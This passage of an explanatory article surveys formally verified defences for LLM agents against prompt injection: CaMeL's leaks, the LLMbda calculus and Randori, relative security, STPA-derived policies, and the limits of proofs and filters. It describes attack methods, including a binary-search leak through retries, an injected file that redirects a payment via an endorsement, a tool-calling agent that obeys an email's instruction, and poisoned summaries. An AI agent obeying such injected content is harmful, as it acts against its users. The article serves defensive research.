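At the end, `rich` is labeled public in both runs, but its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to `rich`, so the label stays public even though the skip depended on a secret.

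In 2009, Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan described a remedy in which the interpreter stops the program as soon as code in a branch that depends on secret data tries to change a public variable. Here, if the balance is high, the program would stop when it tries to set tmp to false. An observer could still learn something from whether the program finishes, but termination-insensitive noninterference allows that leak. Once stopped, the program also can't test the balance against another threshold.

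The example exposes a gap in CaMeL's tracking. The planning model writes the program before it receives untrusted data, so to exploit the gap, an outsider would first need a way to influence what the model writes.

### A retry loop outside the tracking

When a CaMeL program fails, ordinary Python code asks the model for another program and starts again. This retry loop is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, so each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on how the previous one ended. A leak of one bit per run, which would matter little in a single run, can therefore add up over repeated attempts.

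Suppose a program breaks the policy only if the balance is over $500,000. Whether CaMeL blocks that program reveals one bit to the retry loop. The next program can test $250,000 or $750,000, depending on the result. Twenty such attempts are enough to identify one of about a million possible balances, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the information that passes between attempts, but this has no formal guarantee. Limiting retries would also limit the leak, to about one bit per attempt. A complete solution has to track the retry loop as well as the programs it runs.

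### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues put the whole agent, including its retry loop, inside one small programming language called LLMbda (pronounced "L-L-Em-da"). It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. The main additions are:

- **Labelled values.** Every value carries a label, and every operation passes the labels of its inputs on to its result.
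- **Conversations.** The program keeps a list of the messages it has exchanged with the model. One label covers the whole list, so sending the model an untrusted email makes the conversation untrusted. A program can clear the conversation, or fork it, which means working in a temporary copy and then returning to the original.
- **Generated code.** The model's reply can itself be a program. It runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.
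- **Endorsement.** An explicit command marks an untrusted value as trusted. It can't make a secret value public.

An LLMbda programmer can build a quarantined model using only forking and clearing. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, uses the copy to ask about the untrusted text, and returns only the answer. The answer keeps its untrusted label, but the main conversation stays untainted. FIDES and CaMeL build this separation into their architecture, whereas LLMbda lets the programmer decide where to use it.

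Austin and Flanagan's rule also applies to conversations. Suppose a program tells the model in a public conversation to remember that x is false. If a secret bit is 1, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. The interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because the conversation is public and the branch depends on the secret bit. Otherwise the model's last answer would reveal the bit.

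Garby and colleagues tried the meeting reminder with two programs. The first, an ordinary tool-calling loop with GPT-4o, obeyed the instruction in Bob's email and sent him a cancellation. In the second, GPT-5.2 wrote the plan before the program read the email, a quarantined model extracted Bob's address, and the program sent the reminder. The two runs used different models, so the comparison alone is weak evidence. But the second program's mail tool also checked that the subject and body were trusted. For a program with no endorsements, noninterference guarantees that no wording in Bob's email could have changed the subject or body, though the attacker might still have changed the address.

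Generated code can also contain endorsements, but an endorsement can't give a value a more trusted label than the code that performs it. Code from an untrusted conversation runs under an untrusted label, so an attacker's endorsement of his own text has no effect unless an earlier endorsement has already made that text trusted.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem covers every LLMbda program that uses no endorsements. If two starting states differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, the outputs that the observer can see have compatible distributions. This holds for both secrets and untrusted data. The theorem also covers programs that the model writes during the run, and makes no assumption about what code an attacker might get the model to write.

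The proof uses a second, imaginary way of running the program. Whenever a computation's label rises above what the observer may see, this version skips the computation and returns an empty result. It has three properties:

1. It produces each visible output at least as often as the real program does, because it skips computations that might have stopped the run.
2. It gives the same distribution for both starting states, because it never uses the data in which they differ.
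3. Its probabilities add up to at most 100%.

Its output distribution is therefore the ω that the definition of compatibility requires.

A second theorem guarantees that programs with endorsements protect secrets, regardless of what the untrusted inputs are or which ones the program endorses. The guarantee does not extend to integrity, because endorsements are meant to let untrusted data influence trusted actions.

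### A proof about the program that runs the agent

Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. Lean accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from the rules, so readers don't have to check the steps by hand. They still have to check that the theorem expresses the property they care about.

Proofs about software often describe a simplified model of a program rather than the program that runs, so the program may contain a mistake that the model lacks. In CaMeL, for example, the Python code is effectively the only full definition of the label rules, and Garby and colleagues found that this code marked untrusted values as trusted when they were inserted into a piece of text.

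The LLMbda interpreter, which runs the agent and calls the language model, is a Lean function, and the theorems are about that function. Garby and colleagues prove that it produces exactly the probabilities that LLMbda's definition prescribes, so the proof would have failed if the interpreter had been missing a label rule. To their knowledge, this is the first language model harness with such a proof. Every agent written in LLMbda gets the guarantee without a new proof.

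The proof does not cover the language model. The theorems represent it as an "oracle", a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a reply. When the agent runs, ordinary network code gets the reply from the model's provider, and the proof depends on assumptions about that step.

### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda to find out whether it would still be useful under such strict rules. They tested it only on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

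Randori replaces CaMeL's retry loop with a practice phase. The model first tries its program on artificial data, where payments have no effect and every file contains the same placeholder text. It can correct its mistakes without reading anything an attacker wrote. It then writes a final program, which runs on the real account without retries. The model may include endorsements in this program but must choose them before seeing any outside data.

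The table gives the share of user tasks that each agent completed when not under attack, averaged over three attempts per task. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsements | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |

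Randori did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks, but the margins of error are around 20 percentage points because there are only 16 tasks. Under attack with MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without checks completed 72.2% of tasks and Randori 59.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but if the results are treated as independent, the margin of error on this 12.7-point difference is only about 10 points, so Randori may have a real disadvantage there. One likely reason is that models are trained on a lot of Python but no LLMbda.

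Randori completed far more tasks than CaMeL with policy checks, but the comparison favours Randori because its policies are looser. When it schedules a payment, for instance, the amount has to be trusted but the recipient doesn't. An attacker might be able to redirect such a payment without breaking the policy, and a noninterference theorem would not prevent that. Randori also allows endorsements, which some of the tasks require.

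Each of the three models ran all 144 pairs of user and injection tasks three times, for 1,296 attacked runs. The attacker succeeded in two of them. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that wouldn't appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program first is normally enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs are a better test of the labels. They account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks.

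Even without policy checks, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but 5 of the 622 attacked runs for which Garby and colleagues report results. In two of the five, writing the program first didn't protect the agent because the user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file, and the model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Because so few attacks succeeded, the benchmark provides little evidence of how much Randori's labels add, and the case for them rests mainly on the theorems.

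### Why two attacks succeeded

Both successful attacks involved the same pair of tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request.

The model had written its program before reading the file. The payment tool accepts only a trusted recipient, so to carry out the request, the program had to take the payment details from the file and endorse them. The interpreter then read the attacker's file, marked the details as trusted and let the payment through.

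This is consistent with both theorems. The first applies only to programs without endorsements. The second protects secrets, which the attacker didn't need to learn. The attack changed a trusted action through an endorsement that the program explicitly allowed.

Without the endorsement, the payment tool would have rejected the recipient, but it would also have rejected a genuine bill in the same file. Labels can't distinguish the two, because both are text from an untrusted source. The original evaluation of CaMeL found the same attack and placed it outside its threat model.

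An operator could limit endorsements to a fixed list of values, as with FIDES's restricted answers. This works for choosing a category of email, but not for paying a new bill, which may name any account. Garby and colleagues also describe an endorsement that rejects values the program has already endorsed, which prevents one mistaken endorsement from enabling others. It wouldn't have stopped these two attacks, since a single endorsement was enough. The bank could keep a list of approved payees or show the user the account number before paying.

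### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys injections

Useful agents often have to act on what they read, so another approach is to redefine security. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent also leaks.

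This removes the need to write a separate policy for each task that says which secrets the agent may release. But it also allows every leak that the plan itself causes. If the plan sends a private file to the wrong person, both agents leak it, and the real one still counts as relatively secure.

Dongol proves that a simple rule achieves relative security for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could trigger. Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker, verified the result. In the meeting reminder example, the agent would lose the mail tool as soon as it read Bob's email, if an injection could trigger that tool. The theorem also assumes that each injection causes only one tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of what happens during the run.

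## What the proofs leave out

Like Dongol's theorem, every proof about an agent rests on assumptions. Someone who hears that researchers have proved a harness secure may conclude that the agent is safe, but this takes at least five further premises:

1. The formal property expresses what people want.
2. Labels and tool descriptions are correct when data and tools enter the system.
3. Every relevant flow of information passes through the part that the proof covers.
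4. The tools, operating system and hardware behave as the proof assumes.
5. The property covers the harm that matters.

Any of these can be false while the proof remains valid.

### Translating wishes into formal rules

A proof checker can confirm that a program satisfies a rule, but not that the rule matches what its author meant. People usually say what they want in ordinary language, and few can write formal logic, so letting a language model translate their requests into logic is tempting.

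Some of the clearest measurements of such translations come from automated planning. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning problem as a list of objects, a starting state and a goal, from which software can compute a plan. The benchmark *Planetarium* (2024) gives a model a problem in plain English and compares the model's PDDL with a correct version. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), which used about 13,000 of the benchmark's cases, distinguishes output that is parsable (it follows the grammar), solvable (planning software can process it) and equivalent (it means the same as the correct version). If a user wants a red block on top of a blue one and the model writes a goal with the blue block on top, the output is parsable and solvable but not equivalent, and the resulting plan will produce the wrong stack.

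Dantas and colleagues report in their review that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced PDDL with the right meaning in only 24.8% of cases, and the best fine-tuned model in 34.2%. Yet about 95% of GPT-4o's output looked valid (*Planetarium* gives 94.4% and the review 96.1%). A verifier would check a mistranslated problem just as it would a correct one, and might approve a plan for the wrong goal. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

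These models are old, and current ones may translate much better. The benchmark also covers only three toy domains, such as stacking blocks, and none of its problems is a security policy. For temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, the review cites a study in which 44.4% to 86.11% of translations were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. Progress is hard to measure because someone must first supply a correct translation and a way to compare its meaning with the model's. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could check meaning automatically in the same three domains, but only structure in three others, including logistics.

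A language model doesn't have to write the important rules. Garby and colleagues defined noninterference once for every LLMbda program, and experts can take their time examining that definition. A shop can also set its own refund limit. But noninterference is useful only after someone decides which data is private and who may receive it, and those decisions differ between applications.

### Deriving rules from possible losses

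Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest making these decisions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers use this method in aviation and for autonomous vehicles to look for harm that arises from how parts interact, even if no part is faulty.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work as intended.

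| Step | In the calendar example |
|---|---|
| Identify the people affected | The user and the other people at her meetings |
| List what they value | The user values privacy, and the others want to hear about changes in time |
| Turn each value into a possible loss | Private information leaks, or news of a change arrives late |
| Find behaviour that could cause the loss | The agent includes private details in an email |
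| Write requirements for the losses worth preventing | Emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more; the agent promptly tells all attendees about a change |
| Turn the requirements into rules that software can check | No email may contain data that is private to the user and hidden from its recipient; after each change, the agent must email every attendee |

The rule about private data is an ordinary information-flow policy: only people attending an event may see its details. The rule about notifying attendees concerns the order of tool calls. To enforce such rules, Doshi and colleagues sort actions into those the harness always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those the user must confirm.

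The two rules in the example can conflict. Doshi and colleagues also apply a piece of information's labels to anything derived from it. The meeting's new time depends on the medical appointment, so a strict reading of one rule would forbid the email that the other requires, even if the email mentioned only the new time. The user could resolve this by approving the disclosure. It is better to find such a conflict while writing the rules than after the agent starts sending emails.

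Doshi and colleagues checked a model of their design with Alloy, a tool that searches all possible runs up to a chosen size for violations. Without policies, Alloy quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email address. With policies in place, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The check doesn't cover larger runs, and they haven't yet built the policy engine for real agents. STPA also depends on people thinking of the relevant losses. They recommend it for agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

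### Labels at the point of entry

A user can make a correct labelling system fail by pasting text from a website into her own request. Most designs trust the user's messages, so the harness will treat any instruction in the pasted text as hers. Narisetty and colleagues, who credit Willison with this example, also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data left unlabelled by mistake as trusted. They found no system that adequately specified how to assign provenance at its boundaries.

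Operators can reduce this risk by treating unlabelled data as untrusted. An application could do the same with pasted text until the user endorses it. For tools, Doshi and colleagues propose requiring MCP servers to declare what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A server could also answer "unsure", and the harness would then ask the user.

A dishonest supplier could still declare false labels. A company can check its own tools and limit its agents to certified tools or trusted suppliers. Doshi and colleagues hope software may eventually check some labels against a tool's code. Until then, the proof shows only that the harness handles the labels correctly, and the company needs other evidence that the labels are true.

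### Leaks around the proved part

A program can reveal a secret through the time it takes to run, even if its outputs contain nothing private. Suppose an agent opens a public web page, reads all of a user's emails about an illness, and then opens the page again. The page's owner can estimate the number of emails from the time between the visits. The LLMbda theorem compares a program's outputs, so it doesn't rule out this leak. CaMeL's developers took measures against a timing leak, according to Narisetty and colleagues, but demonstrated two other working leaks in their own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker can trigger.

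Secrets could also leak through the company that runs the language model, since it receives the conversation and any secrets in it. The theorem doesn't cover what this company stores or who can read it.

Operators can narrow these routes without closing them completely. They can force all of a sandbox's network traffic through one proxy, have the harness send requests at fixed times and, if their data is very sensitive, run the model on their own machines. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the secret. A rough count of emails may not matter to most people, but it could be damaging if it reveals that someone is ill.

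### Tools and machines that differ from the proof's model

Proofs about a harness usually use simplified descriptions of its tools. For example, a proof might treat a calculator tool as something that takes a formula and returns a number. If the actual tool runs the formula as program code, an attacker may be able to use it to take over the machine, even though the harness enforced every rule. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws allowing attackers to run their own code in 11 agent frameworks.

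Hardware can also behave differently from the model used in a proof. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make the rover fail, but they didn't prove anything about short circuits, defective transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

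Even so, removing a fifth of the risk, as in the example, is well worth doing. Researchers can also extend proofs to lower layers, and they have already verified an operating-system kernel. Where no proof is available, a sandbox can limit what a faulty tool can reach. Proofs stop at the physical hardware, where engineers have to rely on testing and on spare parts that take over when something fails.

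### A false summary that breaks no rule

Suppose Ann again asks her agent to send her manager, Ben, a summary of the emails about Project X. In one email, Carla writes that the product failed its load test and the launch should wait. In another, an attacker claims that the test was repeated and the product passed. A quarantined model reads both emails and writes that the product is ready, so Ben approves the launch.

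| Rule | Why the agent complies |
|---|---|
| The decision to send a message must come from a trusted context | It comes from Ann's request |
| The recipient must be trusted | Ben's address is in the developer's system message |
| Private data may go only where a trusted decision sends it | Ann asked the agent to inform Ben |
| Untrusted data must not affect trusted outputs | The attacker changed only the body of the message, which the system labels as untrusted |

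The attacker has caused a harmful decision without changing which tool calls the agent makes. Noninterference also holds, because without the attacker's email the agent would still send one message to Ben, and only the untrusted text would differ. Ben made the harmful decision, and he is outside the system that the proof describes.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL is explicitly not meant to prevent misleading summaries, a problem they expect to grow as people act on more text written by agents. Certificates for retrieval don't help much here, because Carla's email is the only honest source.

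The best response is to show the reader the labels. The harness records which emails the quarantined model read, so it can list their senders below the summary and mark those from outside the company. It could also have the model summarise each email separately, so that Ben sees the two conflicting claims side by side. Ben could then call Carla before deciding. The labels wouldn't guarantee a true summary, but they would give Ben a reliable record of who might have influenced it.

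### Why researchers don't verify the model itself

A proof that the model always follows the user's intent would prevent many of these failures, but nobody has formally defined what it means to follow someone's intent. Two people can send the same request for "the latest figures" when one wants last month's final numbers and the other wants today's draft. A definition that uses only the text of the request will be wrong for one of them. A correct definition would also have to distinguish a to-do list that the user wants the agent to carry out from an email that she only wants summarised.

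Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks. One is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input don't change the result. For an image x and a classifier f, the property is

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x),

where ε is the largest change allowed. This makes sense for a photograph with a little noise, but a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. A model that responded identically to "pay this invoice" and "don't pay this invoice" would be robust and useless.

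Size is another obstacle. In a common type of network, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verification tools use approximations to avoid checking every combination, but these tend to become less precise in larger networks. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the practical limit for properties such as local robustness at about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. This is a rough figure from a secondary source. Language models can have many billions of weights, and they repeat their computation for each token in a context of thousands.

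LLMbda avoids both obstacles because its guarantee holds even if the model follows every injected instruction, but the guarantee can't establish that the model's summaries are accurate.

### Content filters and the halting problem

Developers could leave the model unverified and filter its output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can be perfect if it has to judge programs by their behaviour. They rely on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

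The following version of the argument uses a filter that looks for programs that delete the user's files:

1. Suppose the filter can tell from any program's text whether the program will delete the files.
2. Take any program p, and write a new program that first simulates p without any outside effects and then deletes the files.
3. The new program deletes the files if p eventually finishes, and never does so if p runs forever.
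4. The filter could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because computers have finite memory and models write texts of limited length. They still expect the problem to be hard in practice, and point to the difficulty of detecting disguised malware.

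In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint from November, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Without such an algorithm, any filter that stops all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. Even so, for any fixed probability distribution over the model's outputs, some filter stops every forbidden text and blocks harmless ones as rarely as one likes, although no general method can construct such filters. If the length of outputs is limited, a perfect filter exists in principle, since a finite list of forbidden texts would be enough.

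Enforcement outside the model avoids the problem because a monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Let H be the list of forbidden actions, and a the next action that the program requests. The monitor can use the rule

stop the program if a ∈ H, and otherwise let the action run.

A computer can always check this. In the example, the monitor waits until the program tries to delete the files and then stops it. If p runs forever, the program never makes the attempt and the monitor never acts. The monitor therefore prevents every deletion and stops only programs that would have deleted something. This still depends on a correct specification, because H must list the right actions, and on a monitor that can't be bypassed and observes each action in time to stop it.

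A monitor has no such advantage when the harm lies in the text itself. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that has to decide whether a text is forbidden before delivering it faces the same problem as a filter. The harness can easily check that an email is going to Ben, but it can't determine from that whether Carla's product passed its test.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

The gap between actions and their consequences is also central to a wider dispute about AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier can check the system before it runs or while it is running.

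Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic model of most of the world. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, researchers would have to predict its effects on a human body. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also expects that researchers couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough even with the right model. He concludes that the approach will yield at best rough estimates over short periods.

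Agustín Martínez-Suñé replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's article says that the actual proposals are often narrower than the ones he attacks. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body.

Allowing probabilities helps, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the model. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p according to the model, and the model's probabilities can differ from the real ones by up to d. The real probability of harm can then be as high as

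p + d.

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, the guarantee is no better than 5.1%. A better proof can reduce p, but establishing d requires observation and experiment.

Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of its proponents, asks how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. A model that allows every conceivable reaction is easy to build but can't rule out any harm. To prove that a summary won't mislead Ben, one would need a model that excludes some conceivable reactions but still includes every one he might have.

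Formal verification of software is less disputed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the wider programme in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Proofs about a harness fall in this less disputed area because a harness is a program, which is already a formal object. The critics' objection applies once someone infers from the proof that Ben will make a good decision or that no patient's illness will become known.

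### The evidence from 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of formal rules, verification and enforcement for agents. They found no approach that was at once sound (never approving an unsafe plan), complete (never rejecting a safe one), scalable, faithful to the meaning of people's requirements and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. Model-checking systems, which search all possible runs for violations, handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, but a long programming task may take hundreds. Tools that analyse a plan in advance can handle larger workflows, but only if the steps are fixed, and most agents choose their steps as they go.

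The review also rates the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research. None reached High, two were Moderate, and seven were Very Low, a rating which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The figures of 24.8% for translation and 34.2% for the verifier tax are both rated Very Low. The two Moderate claims are that none of 16 tested agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that over 90% of translations into temporal logic are grammatically correct. These ratings are generous, because the review starts each claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

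Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions as the model writes a tool call. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C generates a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. So enforcement can make an agent more useful when it helps the model find a permitted alternative. But the tests covered only retail and airline tasks with known rules, and the review rates the evidence for perfect compliance in such settings as Very Low.

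Only one person selected the review's studies. In a later check, three of the authors agreed that 11 relevant studies were missing and that 3 of the included ones didn't meet the review's criteria. The 38 studies also don't include FIDES, CaMeL or Progent, so the ratings don't apply directly to the main systems that control information flow and tool permissions.
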